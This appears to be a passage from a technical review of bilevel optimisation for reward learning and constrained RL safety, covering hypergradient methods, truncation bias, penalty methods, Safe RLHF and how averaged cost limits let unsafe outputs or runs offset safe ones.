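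In the closest recent approach, Saxena and Aggarwal evaluate each outer setting by the policies that a particular training algorithm returns, averaged over the randomness of training. This works for neural policies and needs no assumption about ties. But an average can hide failures. A 5% average rate of harmful answers could mean that every run produces them 5% of the time, or that one run in twenty produces only harmful answers. Their limits on the inner gap are also averages over runs.

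A designer who plans to deploy a single trained policy can measure its rate of harmful answers directly, without considering the rest of the near-optimal set. This may well be enough for common prompts. The worst-case guarantee is more useful when developers will train again on the same reward, because testing one policy gives them little information about the policy the next run will produce.

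## How does an unfinished inner training run distort the outer update?

The protections in the previous section apply to a reward that the designer has already chosen. Most methods choose the reward by gradient descent, using the hypergradient. In theory, the policy is fully trained on each reward before the reward is updated, but in practice the method uses the policy that the inner run has produced so far. How much this distorts the update depends on how the method computes the hypergradient.

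### Implicit differentiation

As before, let $g=-J$ be the inner cost. Let $y^*(x)$ be the inner solution, which for now is unique. The outer value $\psi(x)=f(x,y^*(x))$ depends on $x$ both directly and through the policy:

$$\nabla\psi(x)=\nabla_x f+\Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_y f .$$

The unknown is $dy^*/dx$, the policy's response to a change in the reward. If no limit on $y$ binds, the slope of $g$ is zero at $y^*(x)$ for every $x$, so it stays zero as $x$ changes:

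$$\nabla^2_{yx}g+\nabla^2_{yy}g\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0 .$$

Solving for the response and substituting it gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla\psi=\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}g\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}g\big]^{-1}\nabla_y f .$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{yy}g$ is the inner Hessian, which describes how the inner cost curves in each direction. The formula divides by this curvature, so the Hessian must be invertible. If the cost is flat in some direction, the equation can't determine how far the policy moves in that direction. Without a regulariser, the running example has this problem everywhere, because its inner cost is linear in $q$.

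Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, use this formula for a learner that infers another agent's reward while interacting with it. Their inner problem fits that reward by maximum likelihood, with a small quadratic penalty on the parameters. They argue that the penalty makes the Hessian positive definite because the negative log-likelihood is convex. With a neural-network reward it generally isn't convex, and a small penalty may not be enough to make the Hessian positive definite. They solve the corresponding linear system with an iterative method instead of inverting the Hessian.

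The derivation assumes that the slope of the inner objective is zero, which isn't true at an unfinished policy. A program can still evaluate the formula at that policy, but the result is generally not the derivative of $\psi$. If the smallest curvature is $\mu$, moving the policy by $d$ can change the inverse Hessian by an amount proportional to $d/\mu^2$.

In the running example, with an entropy bonus of strength $\tau=0.01$ and a margin of 0.01, the policy's response contributes $q(1-q)/\tau$ to the hypergradient, where $q$ is the probability that the policy gives the acceptable answer B. The fully trained policy has $q=0.269$, so this term is 19.7 and descent lowers the margin, as the designer wants. If training began with a policy that nearly always gave the harmful answer A and stopped at $q=0.01$, the term would be only 1.0, and the update would be about a twentieth of its proper size.

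### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, called unrolling, treats the inner run itself as a long formula and differentiates it. If the run takes steps $y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\nabla_y g(x,y_t)$, the chain rule gives the sensitivity $Z_t=dy_t/dx$ one step at a time:

$$Z_{t+1}=\big(I-\eta\nabla^2_{yy}g\big)Z_t-\eta\nabla^2_{yx}g,\qquad Z_0=0 .$$

This needs no inverse, and after $T$ steps it gives the exact gradient of $f(x,y_T(x))$. But $f(x,y_T(x))$ is the objective of a different problem, in which every policy trains for exactly $T$ steps. The resulting error is called truncation bias.

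Suppose the inner cost is $\tfrac12(y-x)^2$, training starts at $y=0$, and the step size is 0.1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to $x$, so $y_T=(1-0.9^T)\,x$. The designer wants $y=1$ and imposes the outer constraint $y\le 1.1$. With short inner runs, the outer search compensates for the missing training with a larger $x$.

| Inner steps $T$ | $x$ chosen | $y$ during the search | $y$ after full training |
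|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.44 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The policy meets the constraint in every row when the search ends, but full training on the same $x$ violates the constraint unless the search used at least 23 inner steps. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found a similar bias in learning-rate tuning, where short training runs led to rates that were too small for long runs.

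Unrolling a long run takes a lot of memory, so some methods train for many steps but differentiate through only the last $K$. Shaban and colleagues (2019) showed in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that the resulting gradient error shrinks exponentially with $K$ when the inner cost is strongly convex near its solution. In the example, the policy would reach $y=x$, but the computed sensitivity would be $1-0.9^K$ instead of 1.

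This matters when $x$ also carries a direct penalty. With $f=\tfrac12(y-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2$, the correct choice is $x=0.5$. Differentiating through only the last ten steps gives 0.39, and differentiating through only the last step gives 0.09. In reward learning, the direct penalty is typically for fitting the comparison data less well. A short backward pass underestimates how much a change in the reward would improve behaviour, so the search stays too close to the reward that fits the data best.

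### Starting from the previous policy

A warm start begins each inner run from the policy that the last one returned. If the designer in the example raises $x$ by 0.01 per update and allows ten inner steps each time, the policy trails the exact solution by about 0.005. If each run started from zero, the policy would trail by 0.35 at $x=1$. With a warm start, the lag disappears as $x$ settles, so a search with small outer steps ends at $x=1$ instead of 1.54.

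Warm starts correct the policy but not the sensitivity. With the direct cost $\tfrac12x^2$ included, a warm-started search still ends at 0.39 if each update differentiates only its own ten steps. Warm starts are also not essential for efficiency, since Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo reached near-optimal sample complexity without them in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-Level Contraction* (2023).

A warm-started policy also depends on earlier rewards. Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, showed that when the inner problem has several solutions, warm-started and cold-started methods can reach different ones, and that a warm-started inner solution can store a surprising amount of information about the outer objective. In the running example, every policy is optimal at a margin of zero. If the previous margin was slightly negative, a warm-started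 policy keeps answering B, and the designer sees the outer constraint satisfied. A policy trained from scratch on the final reward doesn't depend on earlier rewards, which is one reason to retrain from scratch on learned rewards before trusting them.

### Gradients from a penalty

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by comparing the returned policy $y$ with a reference policy $\hat y$, trained only on the current reward. The gradient with respect to the reward is

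$$\nabla_x f(x,y)+\lambda\big[\nabla_x g(x,y)-\nabla_x g(x,\hat y)\big].$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the two policies become more alike and the bracket shrinks, so a small error in the reference policy $\hat y$ can outweigh it. In the earlier quadratic example with $\mu=1$, where $f=y$ and $g=\tfrac12(y-x)^2$, the returned policy is $x-1/\lambda$ and the correct hypergradient is 1. With an exact reference, the bracket is $1/\lambda$ and the formula gives 1, but if the reference is off by $d$, the formula gives $1+\lambda d$. At $\lambda=100$ and $d=-0.01$, the estimated gradient is zero, although the reference policy's inner gap is only 0.00005. Implicit differentiation would give the right answer here despite this error, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

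Shen and colleagues turn the penalty gradient into an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. Train a reference policy on the current reward until it is approximately optimal.
2. Estimate the gradient of the penalty, using the reference policy in place of the best one.
3. Multiply this estimate by $\lambda$ and add the gradient of $f$.
4. Take one step in the reward and the returned policy together, and project both back into their permitted sets.

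With the value penalty, the reference policy affects only the reward's part of the update, and the returned policy follows an ordinary policy gradient. With the Bellman penalty, the returned policy's update also depends on the values of actions under optimal play. An implementation would have to estimate these values too, although the paper's error analysis treats this part of the update as exact.

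The convergence proof limits the error $e_k$ in the penalty gradient at each outer iteration $k$. With $z_k$ for the reward and returned policy together and $\alpha$ for the outer step size, it requires

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}20\,\lambda^2\|e_k\|^2\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|z_{k+1}-z_k\|^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

The last term is large while the reward and policy are still changing quickly, so early inner runs can be less accurate than late ones. For the value penalty, the error $\|e_k\|$ is at most a constant times the distance between the reference policy and the best policy. A penalty ten times heavier therefore requires a reference policy ten times closer to the best one, which can mean an inner gap a hundred times smaller.

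The inner solver can reach this accuracy in relatively few steps if it converges geometrically. Policy mirror descent, the solver in the analysis, converges geometrically when the inner problem has a regulariser, and it needs on the order of $\log(\lambda^2/\varepsilon)$ steps. If each step halves the squared distance, a penalty ten times heavier requires seven more inner steps. A heavier penalty adds more computation in the outer loop, because it makes the objective steeper and forces smaller outer steps. The total computation is therefore of order $\lambda/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms.

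That total treats the starting value of the penalised objective as a constant, but this value includes $\lambda$ times the initial policy's penalty. Unless that penalty is already as small as about $1/\lambda$, the theorem's bound grows like $\lambda^2/\varepsilon$. Training the initial policy carefully enough to meet this condition avoids the extra factor. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, a regulariser, and smooth returns. In addition, it requires either that every policy can eventually reach every state or that only immediate rewards count.

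Under these assumptions, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised objective is small, but the outer constraints may not hold there. In the running example at $\lambda=200$, adding an entropy bonus of strength 0.001 doesn't remove the trap, a stationary point of that objective where the policy gives the harmful answer about 99% of the time.

An undertrained reference policy also leaves flaws in the reward uncorrected, because the penalty corrects only those that the reference policy has learned to exploit. Suppose the returned policy in the running example always answers B, and there is no regulariser. The penalty lowers the margin with a force of $\lambda$ times the rate at which the reference policy answers A. If the designer raises the weight gradually to 100, a fully trained reference brings the margin to zero, while a reference that answers A half the time leaves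 it at 0.005. If the reference is still a copy of the returned policy, the force is zero and the margin stays at 0.01. This stage could last a long time, because a network that confidently answers B receives almost no gradient towards A. Meanwhile, the estimated inner gap is zero, and the designer sees a harmless policy and no sign of a bad reward.

### What the algorithm achieved in experiments

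Shen and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 10 randomly generated games with 100 states, in which a leader and a follower each had five actions. The baseline let each player improve its own return without considering the other's response. The follower's inner gap fell to about zero with every method. The leader earned more with either penalty than with the baseline, and most with the value penalty.

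These runs used much lighter penalties and shorter inner runs than the theory suggests. The value penalty had a weight of 2 and one inner step per outer iteration, while the Bellman penalty had a weight of 7 and ten inner steps. At a weight of 2, the lemma for the value penalty only limits the gap to the largest possible size of $f$, which is hardly a restriction. The measured gap was far smaller. But the two versions differ in penalty, weight and inner budget, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of inner accuracy.

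The Atari experiments covered Seaquest, BeamRider and MsPacman. The researchers simulated human preferences by always choosing the clip with the higher game score. They collected 576 labelled pairs at the start and 16 more in each round of reward training, and kept the latest 3,000. On Seaquest, the penalty method ended at about the same score as Christiano and colleagues' procedure, with more stable training. On the other two games, it scored higher than that procedure and close to an agent trained on the true score.

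The Atari runs were very sensitive to the coefficient on the outer loss, which started at 0.001 and decayed. The researchers generally chose it so that the outer loss converged stably. If the penalty has a weight of 1 in this version, the coefficient acts as $1/\lambda$, so the effective weight starts at 1,000 and rises. Without access to the true score, a designer would struggle to tell whether a stable setting was also safe.

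In a third test, a designer adjusted the rewards of two competing players in five small random environments. The penalty method, with a weight of 4 and one inner step per iteration, again beat its baseline.

None of these experiments imposes an outer constraint. The game experiments measure returns and inner gaps, and the Atari tests measure the score that also generated the labels. They are good evidence that a rough inner solution can be enough to improve an outer objective. A limit on rare harmful behaviour is a harder test, because a policy could break it without changing these averages much.

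### The effect of the reward on its own data

As Chakraborty and colleagues objected in PARL, ordinary refitting ignores the reward's effect on its own data. Let $D$ be a batch of behaviour from the best policy $\pi^*_x$ for reward $x$, and $\ell(D,x)$ the outer loss on it. Saxena and colleagues write out both effects:

$$\nabla\psi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x\ell(D,x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(D,x)\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\nabla_x\log\pi^*_x(a\mid s)\Big].$$

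Ordinary refitting holds the batch fixed, so it uses the first expectation. The second accounts for the change in how likely the policy is to produce each batch.

In the running example, refitting can miss the entire update. The term $-q$ in $f$ is the average of a loss that is $-1$ for each B and 0 for each A. At the original margin of 0.01, the reward fits the comparisons as well as it can, so the first expectation is zero. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.01, the second expectation is 19.7. A method that drops the second expectation makes no update and keeps a reward whose best policy gives the harmful answer 73% of the time.

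Kusaka and colleagues tested a similar omission in a small game. The leader earns a point whenever the follower moves from state 0 to state 1. From state 1, the leader can force the follower back to state 0, which lets the leader score again but costs the follower a point. A leader that ignores the follower's response learns to force the follower back almost every time. The follower then avoids state 1, and the leader eventually earns nothing. In three training runs, leaders that accounted for the follower's response learned to let the follower pass and earned much more.

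Including the response isn't enough to make the outcome safe. If $\ell$ measures only how well the reward model predicts people's choices, the second expectation favours any change that makes those choices easier to predict. The search can improve the reward model's accuracy, but also steer the policy away from situations where the model is often wrong. It might favour harmful behaviour if people's choices about it were predictable.

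Computing this term is also the hard part of PARL. Saxena and colleagues say PARL's algorithm is difficult to scale to large networks because it uses the inner Hessian.

### Hypergradients without a Hessian

Saxena and colleagues avoid the Hessian by using a property of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Without restrictions on the policy, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after that action. Its sensitivity to the reward parameters is then

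$$\nabla_x\log\pi^*_x(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\tau}\big[W(s,a)-U(s)\big].$$

Here $W(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $U(s)$ is its average over the policy's actions. The usual methods for estimating returns can estimate both, with the reward's gradient in place of the reward.

The new algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, ignoring logarithms, to reduce the average squared hypergradient to $\varepsilon$. The best earlier result, from a penalty method, was $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 10,000 samples against 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The penalty method's gradient has a squared bias of order $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma=1/\lambda$, and a sampling error of order $1/(\sigma^2B)$ with $B$ samples. Reducing $\sigma$ lowers the bias but raises the sampling error, so keeping both below $\varepsilon$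 takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each of about $1/\varepsilon$ outer updates. The new algorithm avoids this trade-off and needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ samples per update.

The inner run needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ policy updates because the theorem assumes the PL condition for the inner problem. This condition can fail, or hold with a tiny constant, when a network becomes confident. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards and log-probabilities, smooth value functions, and an invertible Hessian at the chosen inner solution, even though the algorithm never computes the Hessian.

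Some of the error doesn't shrink with more training. If the network can't represent the exponential policy or can't estimate returns accurately, the bound includes an error term for each problem. The theorem also concerns a single inner optimum as it moves with the reward, and the proof states its growth condition for a function with only one minimiser. If training ends near a different optimum, the computed gradient is for a policy that the designer doesn't have.

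### When the designer can only watch the policy

Most of these methods require the inner agent's reward to be known, but the leader that Kusaka and colleagues study has to infer it from the follower's behaviour. This is difficult mainly because different rewards can produce the same best policy. Adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the follower's behaviour unchanged but shifts its value function by $-\Phi$. The leader's hypergradient depends on that value function, so an inferred reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give a wrong gradient.

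They solve this by combining observations from several environments. Each time the leader changes its settings, the follower faces new dynamics and reveals more about its reward. If the dynamics vary enough, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The hypergradient error is then at most proportional to the error in the inferred reward parameters. This result assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the follower always plays its best entropy-regularised response. The leader also needs a model or simulator of the environment.

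An unfinished inner run violates the assumption that the follower is optimal, so the leader may mistake incomplete training for a preference. Suppose that in the running example, with the same entropy bonus and margin as above, training stops when the policy answers B half the time. An observer who assumes optimality infers a margin of zero. This estimate misses the harmful answer's advantage, which more training would reveal. The researchers also ran experiments with two kinds of suboptimal follower, but their theory does not cover either kind.

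One of their experiments suggests that a more accurate gradient isn't always more useful. A leader set the insulation and airflow of a simulated eight-zone building while a follower controlled the heating and cooling. Over five runs, a leader that inferred the follower's reward did better than one that knew it exactly. The exact gradients were very large and led to a poor local optimum, even though every method clipped its gradients to the same maximum length. The inferred reward was smoother and happened to avoid that optimum. The researchers attribute the better result to the optimisation, not to better gradient estimates. The result means that outer performance alone is a poor measure of inner accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect that inner error will usually help.

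### Inner budgets that grow

A designer doesn't need to choose one inner budget for the whole search. Rough updates may be good enough while the reward is far from its final value, and accuracy matters more later. Mao and colleagues use this schedule for the number of inner steps at outer iteration $k$, counting from zero:

$$t_k=\Big\lceil\tfrac12\,(k+1)^{1/4}\Big\rceil .$$

This gives one inner step for the first 16 outer iterations, two up to the 256th, and five at the 10,000th. After $K$ outer iterations, the average squared hypergradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt K$, which matches a standard rate for bilevel optimisation. So slow growth in the inner budget is enough for this guarantee. The pseudocode appears to use warm starts, which would help explain why so few steps are enough. (As printed, it saves the estimate from before the last inner step, so a budget of one would change nothing.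 This is presumably a slip.)

The guarantee assumes that the reward models are four times continuously differentiable and relies on the strong convexity discussed above. In four test environments, the method's final returns were within about 5% of those of a baseline that knew the true rewards. However, the inner problem in this paper fits a reward, and the quadratic penalty leaves few flat directions. Training a policy may need a budget that grows much faster, especially if the harmful behaviour appears only late in training. The outer update cannot respond to that behaviour until the inner run is long enough for it to appear.

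## What happens when the safety constraint is part of the inner problem?

When the safety constraint is part of the inner problem, it applies during training, so an inexact inner solver can fail by earning too little reward or by exceeding the safety limit.

### Constrained decision processes and multipliers

The usual model for this inner problem is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each action, probabilities for the next state, and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost $C$:

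$$\max_y\; J_r(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le d .$$

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, $C$ is the average cost of a reply.

Most solvers work with the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

$$L(y,\nu)=J_r(x,y)-\nu\,\big(C(x,y)-d\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\nu$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price with a step size $\eta$:

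$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta\,(C-d)\big).$$

The designer chooses the limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that enforces it. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

The Slater condition keeps that price finite. It requires at least one policy $\bar y$ that meets the limit with some slack $s>0$, so $C(\bar y)\le d-s$. If policies can randomise freely, then at the right price $\nu^*$ no policy has a higher Lagrangian value than $J^*$, the best reward that the limit allows. Applying this to $\bar y$ gives

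$$J_r(\bar y)+\nu^*s\le J^*\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nu^*\le\frac{J^*-J_r(\bar y)}{s}.$$

If the strictly safe policy earns 1 less reward than the best permitted policy and satisfies the safety constraint with a slack of 0.1, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is at most 10. For the same reward gap, this bound grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the right policy

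Suppose a designer can choose between three policies, with a cost limit of 0.5.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | 1 | 1 |

The moderate policy is the best one within the limit. If we replace the limit with a fixed weight $w$ and maximise reward minus $w$ times cost, the cautious, moderate and reckless policies score $0$, $0.4-0.5w$ and $1-w$. The moderate policy beats the cautious one only if $w$ is below 0.8 and the reckless one only if $w$ is above 1.2, so no weight selects it.

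An adjustable multiplier doesn't select the moderate policy either. The reckless policy scores highest when the multiplier is below 1, which pushes the multiplier up until the cautious policy scores highest and the multiplier falls again. Training ends up alternating between these two policies, with an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. If the designer allows random choices between policies, this even mixture is the correct answer, because the limit applies to average cost and the mixture has a higher average reward than the moderate policy, although it breaks the limit half the time.

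Penalising only the excess over the limit changes the result, which also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison with the limit.

| Training objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward minus $w$ × cost | Cautious or reckless |
| Reward with an adjusted multiplier | Alternation between cautious and reckless |
| Reward minus $w$ × excess of the average cost, $w>1$ | Even mixture of cautious and reckless |
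| Reward minus $w$ × average of each policy's excess, $w>1.2$ | Moderate |

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a sequential example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the optimal policy. They add the current multiplier to the policy's input and keep updating it while the policy acts. In the three-policy example, such a policy would switch between cautious and reckless behaviour within a single run, so a long run would meet the limit on average. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far, rather than the multiplier, to the state, so the policy can detect when its own run is about to exceed the limit.

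### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained framework to language models. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together trained a cost model meant to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below.

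The researchers first required every reply to have a harm score of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that for every possible reply, so they limited the average score instead and trained with an adjustable multiplier on that constraint. Three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, cut the share of replies that crowdworkers flagged as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. New data probably explains some of the drop, since from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model to find weaknesses and added the successful prompts to the training set.

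Comparing the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates its effect. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved performance on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

A limit on average cost has the weakness that the three policies illustrate. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this weakness safety compensation, because a reply with a cost of −10 offsets one with a cost of 5. When they evaluated the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, its average cost was −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated 9.42% of its replies unsafe. Their method penalises the positive part of each reply's cost, so safe replies can't offset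 unsafe ones, and it lowered that share to 3.92%. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4 is a more independent judge. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% of the new model's replies safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF.

This stricter requirement violates the Slater condition. The positive part of a cost is never negative, so no policy can bring its average below zero, and the bound on the Lagrange multiplier no longer applies. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight that only increases, up to a cap. Because of the cap, some violations may still gain the policy more reward than the penalty takes away.

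*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, aiming for a lower cost at every quantile. But the training constraint adds up the improvements at quantiles where costs fall and ignores the quantiles where they rise. Suppose every reply from the reference model costs 0, while half of the new model's replies cost −2 and half cost 3. The total improvement is 1, which satisfies a required improvement of 1, although the average cost has risen to 0.5. The paper also proposes giving the upper quantiles more weight, which reduces this problem. In the experiments, the method made replies more harmless than Safe RLHF did, including on an unfamiliar set of test prompts.

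All of these methods rely on the cost model, which can be wrong about individual replies. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score to a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data. They attribute this to the words "dangerous" and "unethical" in the refusal. They also point out that $k$ replies to a prompt supply $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so training the cost model to rank one safe reply as less safe than another can make it score the first as unsafe.

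Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier to compute costs and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two classifiers used different data, so these results don't show which kind of cost model is better.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates its reply.

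### The dispute over fixed penalties

Outside language models, *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the most direct case against fixed weights, and urges deep-learning researchers to adopt constraints. Its example, a continuous analogue of the three policies, is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ no larger than some limit below 1. Any weight below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives $x=0$, which uses none of the room the limit allows. Damped multiplier updates found the correct $x$ at the limits tested, but the updates don't converge without damping.

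Ramirez and colleagues also tested how hard each method is to tune. A classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights met the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised classifier that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight.

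Their other argument concerns accountability. Raising a cost limit is an open relaxation of a requirement, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They accept the use of penalties for soft preferences, and they acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on training data may be violated on new data.

Pandit and colleagues come closest to a reply, since they defend a fixed weight for language models. They object that multiplier methods guarantee the limit only on average over training iterations, and that averaging a large model's parameters is impractical. Their penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, which is compatible with the position paper because its criticism exempts penalties on violations.

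The theorem behind their method resembles the lemma for the value penalty. If rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$ and the penalty weight is at least $2R/\varepsilon$, an exact optimum of the penalised problem exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. (The paper gives $R/\varepsilon$, but two rewards in that range can differ by $2R$.) With $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight has to be at least 100. In practice the researchers use a moderate weight and rely on experiments to show that it is enough.

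### An outer problem built around the solver

None of these methods accounts for how the policy's response affects the choice of reward and cost models. Saxena and Aggarwal add that outer search. The outer variable $x$ now contains the parameters of both models, and the exact solution of the constrained inner problem may change abruptly with $x$ or fail to be unique. As mentioned earlier, they instead average the outer objective over the policies that a particular solver returns:

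$$\Phi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_x}\big[f(x,\,y(Z))\big].$$

Here $Z$ is the complete record of one training run, $P_x$ is the distribution of such records when the solver trains on $x$, and $y(Z)$ is the resulting policy.

The solver runs for $K$ rounds. In each round it takes a natural policy gradient step, which adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's choices, and then updates the multiplier, keeping it between zero and a cap. At the end it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. Under the paper's assumptions, this policy satisfies

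$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shortfall in reward}]\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\frac{C_r}{\sqrt K},\qquad \mathbb{E}[C-d]\le C_s\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\frac{C_c}{\sqrt K}.$$

The shortfall is measured against the best policy within the limit. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ reflects how well the policy network can represent the required updates, and more training doesn't reduce it. The other constants depend on the problem. Apart from the error due to $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$, reaching an accuracy of $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds.

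The paper's guarantees require the Slater condition to hold uniformly, meaning that for every reward and cost model the outer search might try, some policy must satisfy the constraint with at least the same positive slack $s$. If the reward for each action lies between $-R$ and $R$, two policies' returns can differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$, so the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most $2R/((1-\gamma)s)$. The paper sets the cap on this multiplier to at least twice that bound. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $s=0.1$, the cap is at least 4,000.

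Refusing everything, the obvious strictly safe policy for a chatbot, works only if every candidate cost model scores refusals as safe. This condition can fail, as it did when Safe RLHF's cost model scored a refusal as unsafe.

**The encoding.** To improve $x$, the designer needs the gradient of $\Phi$, although $x$ affects the policy through thousands of updates. The solver avoids differentiating through them by never using a reward directly. Whenever the reward model outputs $r$, the solver replaces it with a random signal:

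$$+2R\ \text{ with probability }\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{r}{4R},\qquad -2R\ \text{ with probability }\ \tfrac12-\tfrac{r}{4R}.$$

The average of this signal is exactly $r$. Costs receive the same treatment. Once all the random outcomes are fixed, the returned policy is fixed too, and $x$ matters only through the probabilities of those outcomes. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla\Phi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x,y(Z))+f(x,y(Z))\,S(Z)\big],$$

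where $S(Z)$ adds up the derivatives of the log-probabilities of all the outcomes in the run. The signal uses $2R$ rather than $R$ so that both probabilities stay between ¼ and ¾, which keeps these derivatives bounded. To reduce the noise, the algorithm subtracts the outer objective of the initial policy from $f$ before multiplying by $S(Z)$. This doesn't bias the estimate, because $S(Z)$ averages to zero.

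Even when the inner run is short, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of $\Phi$, but that gradient can differ from the gradient of the exact problem. The encoding also discards information, because the solver starts with the reward model's exact output and then randomises it. In the running example, the harmful answer leads by 0.01. With $R=1$, a reward of 0.01 becomes $+2$ with probability 50.25% and $-2$ otherwise. The average of 40,000 such signals still has a typical error of 0.01, which is as large as the lead.

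**The number of samples.** If the inner accuracy is $\delta$ and the target for the average squared gradient of $\Phi$ is $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\delta^{-6}\varepsilon^{-2}$ interactions with the environment, ignoring logarithms. Setting both to $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon^{-8}$. The factor $\delta^{-6}$ has three equal parts:

- One inner run takes about $\delta^{-2}$ interactions.
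- Longer runs make $\Phi$ less smooth, which forces the outer steps to be smaller by a factor of about $\delta^{-2}$.
- Longer runs also make $S(Z)$ noisier, which increases the number of outer steps by another $\delta^{-2}$.

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ total is $10^{16}$, ignoring constants, compared with $10^6$ for the unconstrained penalty method that Gaur and colleagues analysed in 2025. Saxena and Aggarwal point out that $\varepsilon^{-8}$ is not a lower bound, so a better method may have a far smaller total.

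An earlier version of the paper, *Sample Complexity Analysis for Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, used penalties for both the inner gap and the cost limit. The latest version replaces these penalties with a multiplier. The earlier version reported a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but for a different objective from the latest version's rate. Its link to the original problem was also weaker, because its main lemma allowed an error in the outer objective of more than $2\max|f|$, which is at least as large as the objective's whole range.

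### What an average allows in a single run

The cost guarantee is an average over training runs, so safe runs can offset unsafe ones. This is safety compensation again, but between whole models instead of individual replies. In the three-policy example, a solver that returns the cautious policy in half its runs and the reckless one in the other half has an average excess of zero, so it satisfies the guarantee even though half the models it produces have a cost of twice the limit.

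How often a run can break the limit depends on how far below it the others can go. If the cost can be at most $b$ below the limit and the average excess is at most $\varepsilon$, then Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C-d\ge t)\le\frac{\varepsilon+b}{t+b}.$$

For the three policies, $b=t=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0$, so the bound is 50%, which the mixture reaches. With $b=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, up to 92% of runs could exceed the limit by 0.1. Bounding the average of only the positive excesses by 0.01 would reduce that maximum to 10%.

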